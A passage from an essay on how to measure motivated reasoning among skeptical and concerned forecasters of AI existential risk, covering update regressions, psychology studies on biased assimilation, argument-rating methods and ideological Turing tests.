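- b_C is the share of a confirming argument's strength that participants use, and b_D is the same share for a disconfirming one. If both are 0.4, people are cautious about all arguments. If b_C is 0.8 and b_D is 0.3, they are updating asymmetrically.
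- d measures how well people hold on to their prior. A value below 1 usually comes from noise in the reported estimates, though it can also mean that people underweight what they believed before.
- a captures a shift that affects everyone regardless of the argument, such as the effect of a news story that week.

Suppose a skeptic and a concerned participant each read an opposing argument and then a friendly one, with ratios of 3 for the alarming arguments and 1/3 for the reassuring ones. The figures in brackets are what Bayes' rule would give from the participant's previous estimate:

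| | Skeptic | Concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 2% | 30% |
| After the disconfirming argument | 2.8% (5.8%) | 24% (12.5%) |
| After the confirming argument | 1.2% (0.95%) | 41% (49%) |
| Share of strength used, disconfirming | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Share of strength used, confirming | 0.79 | 0.72 |

The skeptic never moved by more than 1.6 percentage points and the concerned participant once moved by 17, but their responses were about equally lopsided. An investigator should estimate the coefficients separately for each group, because pooling the groups could hide a bias that only one of them has.

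Confirmation bias or distrust of a source or type of argument could also produce a gap between b_C and b_D, so the gap doesn't establish a motive. With all four kinds of argument in the design, the investigator can add a term for theoretical arguments and see whether the gap remains among arguments of the same type.

Familiarity with the arguments can hide a bias. People have usually taken their own side's arguments into account already, so b_C will come out too low for an honest person. Equal coefficients might mean that participants gave too much weight to familiar arguments on their own side, or too little to new ones from the other. Researchers can reduce this problem by using arguments that are new to everyone, or by leaving out those that participants listed as familiar at the start.

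Noise also distorts the measurement if a single opening estimate both assigns someone to a side and serves as their prior. Someone who happens to answer unusually low that day counts as a "skeptic", and their next answer will probably be higher whatever they read. Collecting two opening estimates a few days apart mostly solves this, because the investigator can use the first to assign the side and the second as the prior.

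### The 2023 medians in log-odds

FRI recorded estimates before and after its 2023 exercise but not after each argument, so nobody can fit this regression to the results. The medians are still worth converting:

| | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds | Equivalent likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, 25% to 20% | −5 | −0.29 | 0.75 |
| Skeptical, 0.10% to 0.12% | +0.02 | +0.18 | 1.2 |

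The concerned group's median moved 250 times as far as the skeptics' in percentage points, but only 1.6 times as far in log-odds. The distance between the medians shrank from 5.81 to 5.34 in log-odds, or about 8%, and the skeptics' shift accounts for almost two fifths of that reduction. Their 0.02-point shift makes them look immovable mostly because it is measured in percentage points.

We can't infer from the remaining difference that the skeptics were more biased, or from its small size that the groups were equally open-minded, because each figure is the net result of everything the group encountered in two months. Suppose the concerned group read alarming arguments with a total strength of 1 and reassuring ones with a total strength of −1.29, and gave both full weight (b_D = 1). Their net change would be −0.29. It would also be −0.29 if the reassuring arguments had a total strength of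 −3 and the group gave them only 43% of their full weight (b_D = 0.43).

A median also doesn't show how individuals changed their estimates. With eleven people, it is the sixth-highest estimate, which may belong to different people at the start and the end. If three skeptics went from 0.02%, 0.10% and 0.50% to 0.12%, 0.02% and 0.50%, their median would rise from 0.10% to 0.12%, although one person's odds had risen sixfold and another's had fallen to a fifth. The actual changes varied a great deal. Among the three concerned participants who cited policy news, one went from 60% to 30%, a change of −1.25 in log-odds, while another went from 21% to 18%, a change of −0.19. The result also depends on whether the mean or the median is used. The skeptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, which is a change of −0.16 in log-odds, away from the concerned group.

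Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones, can also look like persuasion. Suppose a person's answers vary between 15% and 35% from week to week for no particular reason. If an organiser recruits people who answered above 30%, some will have answered in a high week, and their later answers will tend to fall without any persuasion. FRI recruited skeptics who had given a probability below 1% in 2022, which could make them look more responsive than they were.

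How much it did so in 2023 is less clear. FRI took new opening estimates in April, so most of the drift from selecting people on their 2022 forecasts should have happened before the exercise began. One skeptic did open at 3%, although the question had become slightly broader by then. During the exercise, the bottom of the skeptics' range rose and the top fell, as regression to the mean would predict. In the concerned group, both the top and the bottom fell. Random variation around a stable group average wouldn't lower both, but news that everyone read might.

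The groups' unequal preparation for the exercise also makes the two figures hard to compare.

### Experiments on evidence that people don't want to hear

Kelly's discussion starts from the classic experiment on unequal responses, which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published in 1979 as *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. They gave 48 students, half supporters and half opponents of capital punishment, summaries of two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they don't. They varied which research method went with which result, so a difference in the quality of the methods couldn't explain the outcome. Students rated the study that agreed with them as better done and more convincing, and said they had moved further towards their original side.

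That last result depends on the method: the researchers asked students how their views had changed, instead of recording the views before and after. Arthur Miller and colleagues used both methods in 1993. Students again said their views had become more extreme, but the before-and-after ratings showed little such change. This is a strong reason to collect a new probability estimate after every argument and never to ask participants whether the argument changed their minds.

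How people judge evidence is also a poor guide to whether it changes their minds. Tappin and Gadsby (2019), in *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain*, argue that much of the famous evidence for biased reasoning is about how people judge evidence, and that Bayes' rule allows people to find evidence more convincing when it fits their prior beliefs. In a 1987 experiment by Kunda, women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical than other people of research linking coffee to a disease in women, but they still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk.

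Tappin and Gadsby also reviewed the backfire effect, in which people become more confident of a belief after seeing evidence against it. In the regression, this would appear as a negative b_D. A well-known 2010 study found the effect for claims about weapons in Iraq, but the same researchers did not reproduce it in a second experiment. Wood and Porter then tested 52 political topics on more than 10,000 people and found no case of it. Guess and Coppock presented evidence on gun control about ten days after a mass shooting in Florida and found hardly any sign of it. Because backfire is rare, an investigator who finds a negative b_D in an AI exercise should check for a misread argument or an unusual theory of what the evidence means, such as Ume's, before suspecting a motive.

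Charles Taber and Milton Lodge's 2006 experiments came closer to what happens in a debate. Participants read arguments for and against gun control or affirmative action, and those who knew the most about politics tended to finish with more extreme views than they started with. Experts on both sides of the AI debate might take that as a warning. But Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand object in *Bayesian or biased?* that Taber and Lodge could not say what an unbiased person would have believed after reading the same arguments, since someone who honestly finds one side's arguments stronger should become more extreme.

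Tappin, Pennycook and Rand supplied the missing benchmark by replacing arguments with simple signals. In their first study, 501 Americans judged how likely 16 political claims were to be true, for example that only 10 cents of every dollar given to the Clinton Foundation went to charity. After each claim they saw the word TRUE or FALSE, knowing that this signal was right two times out of three, so the likelihood ratio was 2 for TRUE and 1/2 for FALSE. Somebody who thought a claim 60% likely and saw TRUE should have raised their estimate to 75%. In a second study, 1,004 participants knew only that the signals were right more often than not, and estimated the accuracy themselves.

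Across both studies there was little sign that people gave more weight to signals that favoured their party. Analytic thinking was only weakly linked to closeness to the benchmark. Test scores had a correlation of about −0.2 with error measured in percentage points and about −0.07 with error measured in ratios. In the second study, people moved much less than their own ratings of the signals' accuracy implied, whether the signals were welcome or unwelcome. In an AI exercise that uses strengths set by the participants, b_C and b_D are therefore both likely to fall well below 1, and only a difference between them would be grounds for suspecting motivated reasoning.

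The researchers also checked for regression to the mean by rerunning the first study with the signals hidden, which meant any apparent updating had to be noise. The link between updating and analytic thinking disappeared, so noise had not produced it in the first study.

These results are hard to apply to AI risk. The claims were partisan but not especially heated, and Tappin, Pennycook and Rand suggest that people might still show a bias on topics such as gun control or affirmative action. People also have much less room to interpret a signal of known accuracy than an essay on superintelligence.

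### Good news and bad news

Economists have looked for asymmetry in how people update their beliefs about their own intelligence and attractiveness, since almost everyone wants to rate well on these. David Eil and Justin Rao ranked people within small groups on an IQ test and on looks, then told them whether they ranked above or below a randomly chosen member of their group. People updated on good news roughly as Bayes' rule requires but discounted bad news. Markus Möbius and colleagues gave students signals, correct 75% of the time, about whether they had scored in the top half on a quiz, and fitted a regression much like the one above. The students updated less than Bayes' rule requires after both good and bad news, but the shortfall was larger after bad news.

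Alexander Coutts gave people signals about their own performance, about questions with money at stake, and about neutral facts that didn't matter to them. They updated asymmetrically in all three cases, and to about the same degree. If people update asymmetrically even when they don't care about the answer, asymmetry on a question they do care about is weak evidence that caring caused it. Participants in an AI exercise should therefore also update on a few neutral questions in the same format, and investigators should check whether the asymmetry is greater on AI risk.

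*Motivated Mislearning* (Bolte and Fan, 2022) reviews the evidence on whether people favour good news and finds it mixed. It cites work by Drobner suggesting that results differ partly because people favour good news more when they don't expect to learn the truth at the end of the experiment. Many forecasters estimating the risk of catastrophe by 2100 won't live to learn the answer, and if a catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to score their forecasts. Laboratory studies in which participants learn their result an hour later could therefore understate how much these forecasters favour good news.

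In Bolte and Fan's own experiment on repeated evidence, people took an IQ test and saw two signals about whether they had scored in the top half. The second signal was equally likely to be new or a copy of the first. When the two agreed, people should have suspected a copy. They did so less readily when the signals were flattering, rating the chance that the signals were independent about 4 percentage points higher. The difference disappeared in a control condition where the signals were about balls drawn at random. The effect was too small to make people's beliefs about their own scores noticeably lopsided.

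Someone engaged in motivated reasoning about AI risk might count five essays that share one argument as five pieces of evidence when the essays support their view, but as one when the essays oppose it. Concerned and skeptical participants both have many chances to do this, because writers on each side cite one another. An investigator can ask participants how much two arguments overlap, then compare their answers for pairs that support their view and pairs that oppose it.

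A dispute between two groups of psychologists shows how an asymmetry can appear without bias. In 2011 Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to estimate their own chances of misfortunes such as developing Alzheimer's disease, told them the average risk, and asked again. People changed their estimates more when the average risk was lower than their own estimate than when it was higher. Punit Shah and colleagues replied in 2016 that simulated people with no bias could produce the same pattern. They also reported five experiments that, judged by a Bayesian standard, gave no evidence of optimism.

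An invented case shows part of the difficulty. Maria and Tom both have healthy habits that cut their odds of a disease to a quarter of the average person's. Maria thinks the average risk is 20% and puts her own at 6%. Tom thinks it is 60% and puts his own at 27%. Both then learn that the average is 40%, and both correctly move to 14%. Each had misjudged the average by 20 points, but Tom's estimate of his own risk fell by 13 points after good news, while Maria's rose by 8 after bad news. A researcher who compared the 40% with Tom's 27% would also think that he had received bad news and become more optimistic.

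Sharot and Neil Garrett replied in 2017 that the bias survived three further tests, so the disagreement is about how much of the effect is an artefact. An AI exercise should record what participants expect the evidence to show before they see it. A survey in which experts put the risk at 5% is reassuring to someone who expected 10% and alarming to someone who expected 1%, whatever their own estimates are.

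### What people believe and what they want

In most of these experiments on politics, people wanted their existing beliefs to be true, so the results couldn't show whether they favoured evidence for what they believed or for what they wanted. To separate the two, Ben Tappin, Leslie van der Leer and Ryan McKay asked people before the 2016 American presidential election which candidate they wanted to win and which they expected to win. For many people, the two answers differed. The researchers then showed them polling evidence that favoured one candidate and asked again. *The Heart Trumps the Head* (2017) reported that people changed their expectations more when the evidence favoured the candidate they wanted. Whether the evidence matched their earlier expectations made little difference.

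AI risk offers a similar separation, because almost no one in either group wants a catastrophe. What a participant would favour depends on the bias:

| If people favour | Skeptics respond more to | Concerned participants respond more to |
|---|---|---|
| What they already believe | Reassuring arguments | Alarming arguments |
| What they hope will happen | Reassuring arguments | Reassuring arguments |
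| Having been right | Reassuring arguments | Alarming arguments |

If the concerned group responded more strongly to reassurance, neither confirmation bias nor a wish to be proved right could explain it. The group's estimates fell in 2023, which fits this pattern, but policy news explains much of the fall. For the skeptics, all three biases predict the same thing, so this comparison can't distinguish among them.

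It also can't distinguish confirmation bias from a wish to have been right, in either group. To separate the two, an investigator can compare forecasters who have published a low estimate with equally skeptical forecasters who haven't. Confirmation bias predicts the same gap between b_C and b_D in both sets of forecasters, while a wish to have been right predicts a larger gap in those who have published. The investigator can make the same comparison between two researchers who both estimate the risk at 25%, one of whom has built a career on warning about it. People who go public may have been more confident to begin with, so the investigator should record confidence too.

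### When opponents agree on the measure

The side diagnosed with more motivated reasoning will probably object to the method, so it is better to agree on the method with both sides first. Bowes and colleagues did this for an old argument over whether conservatives, or people at both political extremes, are unusually rigid. They listed 44 ways researchers had measured rigidity, and each of the rival researchers judged every one. The only one they all accepted was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. A moderator who hadn't taken a side in earlier work analysed the data.

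The two studies included 6,181 Americans after exclusions. Participants rated how accurate a statement was from 0 to 100, saw research supporting it, and rated it again. In the first study, liberals moved towards the evidence by an average of 20.4 points and conservatives by 17.7. In the second, the figures were 14.7 and 12.8. People with more extreme politics also moved 1 to 1.5 points less for each standard deviation of extremity. On every topic, most people moved towards the evidence.

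The researchers agreed on the size of these effects but not on what they meant. Supporters of the theory that conservatives are more rigid could point to a consistent difference, while opponents could reply that it was too small to matter. The researchers had chosen not to fix in advance how large an effect would have to be to matter. Organisers of an AI exercise would benefit from settling this too, for example by having both groups agree beforehand that a difference of less than 0.2 between b_C and b_D counts as no difference.

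Their measure also had a ceiling, because someone who already rates a statement at 90 can't move up by more than 10 points. Supporting evidence may therefore seem to have little effect. Measuring changes in log-odds avoids that limit, but it doesn't solve the other problem the researchers mention, that people may change an answer because they sense that the experimenter expects it. Participants who have just read an argument and are immediately asked the same question again know what the organisers are looking for.

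Only about a quarter of the variation in updating came from stable differences between people. Most of it came from the same person updating differently from one statement to the next. A single stubborn response to one argument is therefore weak evidence of whether a participant is stubborn in general, and a measured gap between two responses is even weaker evidence.

### A test that needs no likelihood ratios

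The regression is only as accurate as the argument strengths entered into it. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, 2021) presents a method that doesn't require them and uses only a series of probabilities that someone has given for the same event.

Augenblick and Rabin measure belief movement as the sum of squared changes in probability. They measure uncertainty as p(1−p), where p is the current probability, so uncertainty is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a Bayesian whose prior is right on average, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

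Let p be today's probability and q tomorrow's. A Bayesian can't expect to move in a particular direction, so the average of q is p. The average squared change is therefore the average of q² minus p². The average fall in uncertainty is p − p² minus the average of q − q². Because q averages p, this also equals the average of q² minus p².

Suppose a participant at 25% is about to read a report that will move them to either 40% or 10%, with equal chances. Movement will be 0.15², or 0.0225, either way. Uncertainty starts at 0.1875 and ends at 0.24 or 0.09, which average 0.165, so the expected reduction is also 0.0225. Another participant goes from 25% to 50% after an alarming essay, then back to 25% after a reassuring one. Their movement is 0.125, but their uncertainty hasn't fallen. One such case might be bad luck, but if it happens on question after question, they are overreacting. Movement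 that is consistently smaller than the fall in uncertainty suggests the opposite fault, in which people become surer without changing their minds much along the way. Confirmation bias can cause this.

The equality holds only on average, so an investigator needs many series of forecasts, and forecasts based on the same news provide less evidence than independent ones. The concerned group's six changes in 2023 were all downward. If they had been independent and equally likely to go up or down, the chance of all six going the same way would have been about 3%. But the participants were all reading about the same policy response, and one welcome surprise can lower everyone's estimate without anyone having reasoned badly.

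The test also can't show whether wishes are involved, because people can overreact or be too cautious even on questions they don't care about. To look for a motive, an investigator would have to compare series in which most of the news was welcome with series in which it wasn't, or compare AI questions with neutral ones.

The test has almost no power at very low probabilities. A skeptic who goes from 0.1% to 0.2% has a movement of one millionth, while their uncertainty has nearly doubled. Average movement would match the average reduction in uncertainty only if such people occasionally jumped to high probabilities or the event occurred, and a two-month exercise is unlikely to include either. The test works better on questions that start nearer the middle and resolve soon, such as whether a company will publish a particular safety evaluation by the end of the month. Weekly forecasts on twenty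 or thirty of those questions would show whether a participant generally overreacts or underreacts, which helps in judging how much of a weak response to an argument about extinction reflects how that person updates on everything.

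## Rating the other side's strongest arguments

An investigator can learn from ratings even when a participant's estimate never changes, because people can still judge an argument they have already taken into account. How much a low rating means depends on who chose the arguments, what participants were asked and how the investigator scores the answers.

### Choosing the arguments

Proponents of a view should choose the arguments for it, because raters who choose what to criticise can pick easy targets. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, published *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which sets out each argument in a few steps and adds some counterarguments. The version on the Effective Altruism Forum also names people who have discussed an argument favourably. Those named for an argument about highly capable AI agents include Eliezer Yudkowsky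 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, so concerned participants could hardly complain that someone had invented a weak version of their case.

The skeptics could complain that the same writers chose both the arguments and the counterarguments. An AI researcher who replied with *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)* thinks the risk is real but far enough away that work on both capabilities and safety can continue. But none of the three objections listed under the argument about AI agents concerns how soon dangerous systems might arrive.

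The arguments should also be reasonably independent. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* warns that its entries often describe the same scenario or rely on the same evidence, so a skeptic who gives five of them low ratings may be repeating a single judgement.

A language model could write up both sides' arguments in the same style, so that the side with better writers doesn't gain an advantage. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a similar use of models with two camps of psychologists who disagreed about when people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The models extracted and organised the competing claims and suggested experiments, which the researchers then refined and ran. Afterwards the camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged. But Mellers and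 colleagues did not compare this method with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so the models may have contributed little to the result. A model built by an AI company is also less obviously neutral in a dispute about whether AI is dangerous. Letting each side correct and approve the model's version of its own case would be safer.

### What the question asks

The question "How strong is this argument?" could mean several things. The argument about AI agents has three steps: people build systems that pursue goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and make the systems capable enough to get their way. If all three happen, it more or less follows that AI will control the future against human interests, so a skeptic could give the argument 7 out of 7 for validity. But suppose the skeptic gives the first step a 50% chance, the second 10% given the first, and the third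 5% given the first two. The argument then supports a probability of only 0.25%. If the skeptic's estimate was already 0.3%, the argument gives them no reason to raise it.

"Valid but weak evidence" is therefore a coherent answer. On a single scale this skeptic might write 7, 1 or 4, depending on what they thought the investigator meant. Separate questions avoid the problem:

- Does the conclusion follow from the premises?
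- If the conclusion is true, how much does it matter for the probability of an existential catastrophe?
- By what factor should the argument change the odds of someone who had never heard it?
- What share of undecided people would it persuade?

In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024), Katja Grace of AI Impacts describes a poll of the American public that shows how a single rating scale can mislead. About 570 people took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. They estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again. One of the eleven was a control, which argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It was rated the third most compelling, even though it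 ranked third from the bottom at raising people's estimates. A reader pointed out that it was a good argument for its claim about music, but not for a catastrophe.

The arguments' effect on people's estimates was also hard to interpret. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising them. As another reader noticed, it implied that experts put the risk at about 5%, while respondents began with an average of 24% and a median of 11%, so many of them had good reason to lower their estimates. In the first round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them. In the main round, which had no counterarguments, 15% lowered their estimates and 20% raised them. An exercise that lists counterarguments under one side's arguments has to do the same for the other side.

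AI Impacts also asked its own readers whether they found each argument compelling. One reader often answered no because they took the question to be whether a catastrophe was likely, and an argument might show only that it was possible. A reader of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* wanted to answer on an odds scale, but suspected that even that would be too hard to do for such arguments.

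Grace's poll does not compare concerned respondents with skeptical ones. A more useful survey here would have AI researchers or forecasters from both camps rate the same arguments for and against. I know of no such survey, though one may well exist.

Organisers also have to decide whether participants give their risk estimate before rating the arguments, since stating a belief might encourage them to defend it. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* reports an experiment that varied the order. Stating beliefs first seemed to make no difference, and people rated arguments that agreed with them higher in both orders. In an earlier experiment with the same materials, this agreement affected ratings about three times as much as argument quality did. Taking the estimate some weeks earlier is still an easy precaution.

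### Scoring the ratings

The simplest score is a participant's average rating for their own side's arguments minus their average for the other side's. This assumes the two sides' arguments are equally good, which they may not be. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West addressed this problem in their Argument Evaluation Test, published in 1997. In each of its 23 items, a character called Dale states an opinion, a critic answers, and Dale replies. Participants rate the strength of Dale's reply and separately say how much they agree with his opinion.

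Eight experts also rated the replies. According to a passage from the paper quoted in the forum discussion *How to test rationality?*, the median of their ratings served as the standard of quality. Stanovich and West then fitted a regression to each participant's ratings:

> rating = constant + w_Q × expert quality + w_B × agreement with Dale's opinion

The weight w_Q measures how closely the participant's ratings follow the quality of the arguments, and w_B measures how closely they follow the participant's own beliefs. Stanovich and West standardize both weights so they can be compared. Someone who judged the replies purely on their merits would have a high w_Q and a w_B near zero.

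An AI exercise can use the same regression, with a variable for whether each argument supports the rater's side in place of agreement with Dale. In the example below, most of the arguments come from AI Impacts' list, but all the ratings are invented. Both raters are skeptics, and all ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Argument | Panel's quality rating | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alarming* | | | |
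| AI agents will have goals that people failed to make safe | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Humans dominate other apes by being cleverer, and AI could dominate humans | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Experts take the risk seriously | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| *Reassuring* | | | |
| Greater competence may not defeat every other form of power | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| AI systems may not tend to have goals that are bad for humans | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Corporations pursue goals too, and they haven't destroyed humanity | 2 | 4 | 4 |

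Both raters give their own side an average of 5 and the other side an average of 2, so their simple scores are the same. But Rater A, who marks alarming arguments harshly, still ranks them in the same order as the panel. Rater B distinguishes good reassuring arguments from poor ones but gives every alarming argument the same mark. If the sides were swapped, the table would describe two concerned participants.

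In rating points, the regression gives both raters a weight of 3 for side, and it gives quality a weight of 0.5 for Rater A and 0.25 for Rater B. Rater B's 0.25 is the average of 0.5 for reassuring arguments and zero for alarming ones. The average doesn't show this difference, so an investigator should estimate the weight for quality separately within each side's arguments.

Three arguments per side are too few for a test, because someone who ranked them at random would match the panel's order one time in six. With five arguments, the chance is one in 120. The opposing set should also mix theoretical arguments with arguments from experience, for the same reason as when measuring updates.

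One person in the forum discussion questioned whether the experts' ratings are objective. This doubt is more serious for AI risk because most people who know the arguments well have taken a side. One remedy is to have proponents rank their own side's arguments and check whether opponents' ratings follow that ranking. If skeptics agree with concerned participants about which arguments for AI risk are stronger, they have at least recognised differences in the arguments' quality.

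### How people rate arguments they disagree with

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, studied how people respond to arguments against their own views. They first recorded students' opinions on issues such as the death penalty and parental consent for abortion. Four to six weeks later, 54 of the students read 14 one-premise arguments, one for each side of seven issues. Edwards and Smith told them to rate how far the conclusion followed from the premise, whether or not they thought it was true.

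On five of the seven issues, students with firm views rated opposing arguments roughly half as strong as arguments for their own side. They also spent longer reading the opposing ones. When they later listed their thoughts about a conclusion they opposed, most were objections. The two exceptions were the death penalty for murderers under 16 and random alcohol checks on drivers, about which the students said they knew relatively little.

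These students were supposed to rate validity, so separate questions alone won't remove the influence of belief. However, the arguments left room for honest disagreement. One was that the death penalty should stay because an executed person never commits another crime. How well that conclusion follows depends on how much weight a reader gives to preventing further crimes compared with, say, the risk of executing an innocent person.

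In a second experiment, Edwards and Smith gave 85 students with similar knowledge of the death penalty a single argument against it. Among those who disagreed with the argument, students with strong feelings rated it lower and listed more objections than students with equally extreme but calmer opinions. They also reworded the same objection more often, although the instructions had asked for distinct thoughts. Researchers studying debates about AI risk could use this measure by having judges count the distinct objections without knowing the participants' estimates. Repetition by either side would be a reason to look more closely, though it could also come from agitation or from having few facts to hand.

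Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found the same tendency in people with scientific training. Advanced graduate students rated research reports higher when the reports agreed with their beliefs, and the effect was larger among those with strong beliefs. A second study surveyed scientists on opposite sides of a real controversy, whether extrasensory perception (ESP) exists. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), he wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 skeptics, of whom 38% and 30% replied. Each respondent judged an invented telepathy experiment, which Koehler had made well or badly designed and given a positive or negative result.

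Both camps favoured results that agreed with them, and the skeptics did so somewhat more, though the difference was only marginally significant. Yet in their written comments the skeptics criticised the well-designed experiment less than the badly designed one, while the parapsychologists criticised both equally. About 40 skeptics replied, too few to make either difference secure, but together the differences show why an investigator should check both how strongly a camp favours welcome results and whether its criticism reflects the quality of the design.

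Experience may reduce the effect of expectations. In a survey summarised in *How prior and p-value heuristics are used when interpreting data*, 623 biologists interpreted scatterplots that differed only in their labels. They tended to see a stronger relationship when the labels led them to expect one, but the most experienced did this less. The effect looks more like confirmation bias than motivated reasoning.

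### Why surprising evidence seems less reliable

The ESP skeptics had a respectable defence. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, quoted in Ricochet's *Halloween Horror*, argued that if we start out thinking deception is more probable than telepathy, sensational results should strengthen our belief in deception. More generally, a surprising result is evidence that something is wrong with its source.

Suppose 80% of studies on some question are sound and report the truth, while the other 20% report "danger" or "safety" at random with equal probability. A person who thinks danger has a 1% probability expects to see a sound report of danger 0.8% of the time and an unsound one 10% of the time. If they see a report of danger, they should give it only a 7% chance (0.8/10.8) of being sound.

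| Prior probability of danger | Chance that a report of danger is sound | Chance that a report of safety is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 89% |
| 25% | 67% | 86% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |

All three people nevertheless give the report the same weight. The chance of a report of danger is 90% if there is danger and 10% if there isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 9 for everyone. The skeptic goes from 1% to 8%, and the person at 25% goes to 75%. Their ratings can therefore differ widely even if everyone updates perfectly.

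This defence helps concerned participants less than it helps skeptics. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% still thinks it unlikely, so they too should find the report of safety more credible. The defence doesn't justify their rating alarming evidence as more reliable merely because of its conclusion. But an argument often supports a narrower claim, such as that advanced AI will resist being shut down, which the same person may think 80% likely. An investigator should ask participants how probable they find each argument's conclusion, and use those answers in the regression instead of a single variable for side.

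After this correction, we can infer little from the size of the gap between the two sides, but the ordering within the opposing set still matters. If two arguments have equally surprising conclusions, the better one should get the higher rating. A low prior can't explain why someone like Rater B notices differences in quality only among welcome arguments. Validity ratings also remain fairly informative, since whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on whether it is true. A surprising conclusion may be a good reason to look for a flaw in the reasoning, but a rater who gives a low mark for validity should be able to identify the flaw. A participant with a directional motive might still pass these checks, because people can recognise a good argument even when they resent it.

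### Low ratings and changes of mind

Like the coffee drinkers in Kunda's experiment, people who rate unwelcome arguments harshly may still change their minds. Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, tested this with 124 students and six issues, including animal testing and climate change. Each student gave their opinions on all six issues, then read six arguments on each of three. The arguments all supported a policy on one issue, all opposed a policy on another, and were evenly split on the third. The students then gave their opinions on all six issues again, including the three they had read nothing about.

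Ratings closely followed prior opinions. The more a student supported a policy, the higher they rated arguments for it and the lower they rated arguments against it. Even so, students moved towards a policy after reading only arguments for it, away from it after reading only arguments against it, and hardly at all after reading a mixture. Their opinions did not become more extreme, unlike those of participants with strong views in Taber and Lodge's *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*. Students with weak convictions drifted towards the middle, and more so on issues they had read about.

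Bardolph and Coulson take this as strong evidence for a Bayesian account over motivated reasoning. It is good evidence that biased ratings needn't make people more extreme. But they had no likelihood ratios for the arguments, so they could show only that students moved in the right direction, not whether they moved far enough. Students moved further towards arguments they had rated highly, whether or not they had already agreed with them. They tended to give lower ratings to arguments they disagreed with, so bias in the ratings could still have reduced how far those arguments moved them.

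An exercise on AI risk that collects both ratings and new estimates for the same arguments can check whether each participant's ratings match their changes in estimate. A skeptic who calls an alarming argument weak, but still raises their odds by the factor they thought appropriate for a newcomer, is better described as a harsh rater than a biased reasoner. A skeptic who calls the argument strong but doesn't change their estimate may have already taken it into account. If so, it should appear on the list of familiar arguments they gave at the start of the exercise.

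## Running an ideological Turing test

In an ideological Turing test, people write the opposing case themselves instead of rating one that somebody else has written. The name comes from Alan Turing's test for machines, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation.

### From hawks and doves to Caplan

Dawes, Singer and Lemons ran an experiment of this kind in 1972. They asked students who were hawks or doves on the Vietnam War to write statements that the typical hawk and the typical dove on campus would endorse. New groups of hawks and doves then judged the statements written for their own side. The economist Bryan Caplan reports in a 2013 Econlib post that the hawks rejected 16 of 40 statements by doves as too extreme, but also 11 of 40 by fellow hawks. The doves, he reports, rejected 9 of 40 statements by hawks and 8 of 40 by fellow doves. The hawks' 40% rejection rate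 for doves' statements would, on its own, exaggerate how often the doves misjudged them, because the hawks also rejected more than a quarter of one another's statements.

The researchers suggested that people may leave out signs of moderation because these are harder to take in, or may exaggerate an opponent's position to weaken the opponent's arguments. Only the second explanation would involve a directional motive. A reader of Caplan's post added that the doves might have been describing different people from those who called themselves hawks. The same could easily happen with AI risk. A skeptic asked to write as a concerned person might imitate somebody who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain, although the median concerned participant in 2023 began at 25%. The instructions should specify whose view to imitate, for example "someone who puts the risk at about 25%".

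Caplan proposed the test under its present name on Econlib (2011). The economist Paul Krugman had claimed that liberals could explain what conservatives think but not vice versa, and Caplan, a libertarian, offered to bet against him. Caplan would join five liberals with doctorates in social science in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would then do the same among five libertarians. Caplan called passing "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom". He warned against comparing people from different fields, since an economist who can't explain a philosopher's theory may never have studied it.

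### Setting up the test

In an early attempt at the test, the libertarian legal scholar Ilya Somin published his best imitation of liberal arguments, and more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he pointed out that he had used little aggressive rhetoric and that readers knew from the start he was a libertarian, so they may have been responding to his known politics and mild tone.

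For AI risk, each participant could write two statements of equal length, say 300 words, in random order. One would give their own reasons for their estimate, and the other would give the reasons they think someone in the opposing group would offer. Paying participants who convince most of the judges would discourage parody. The judges should hold the view they are judging, not know who wrote what, and come from outside the exercise, because people who have debated one another for eight weeks will recognise each other's phrases.

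Style can also reveal which side a writer is really on. A safety researcher may mention "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AIs with very different goals would all find it useful to gather resources and avoid shutdown), while a forecaster may talk about "base rates". Organisers can give everyone the same glossary and have one editor correct all the statements. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) did some of this in a British study, *The Ideological Turing Test*, changing "they might be scared of needles" to "I am scared of needles" and removing sarcastic remarks about opponents. Such editing makes the comparison fairer but also removes evidence of contempt, so an investigator should keep the originals.

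Language models make it easy to cheat, since anyone can ask one for a plausible statement from either side. Participants therefore need to write under supervision, without access to a model. Including a few statements written by a model would also help. If judges accept those as often as genuine ones, the written task is too easy to reveal much about the participants.

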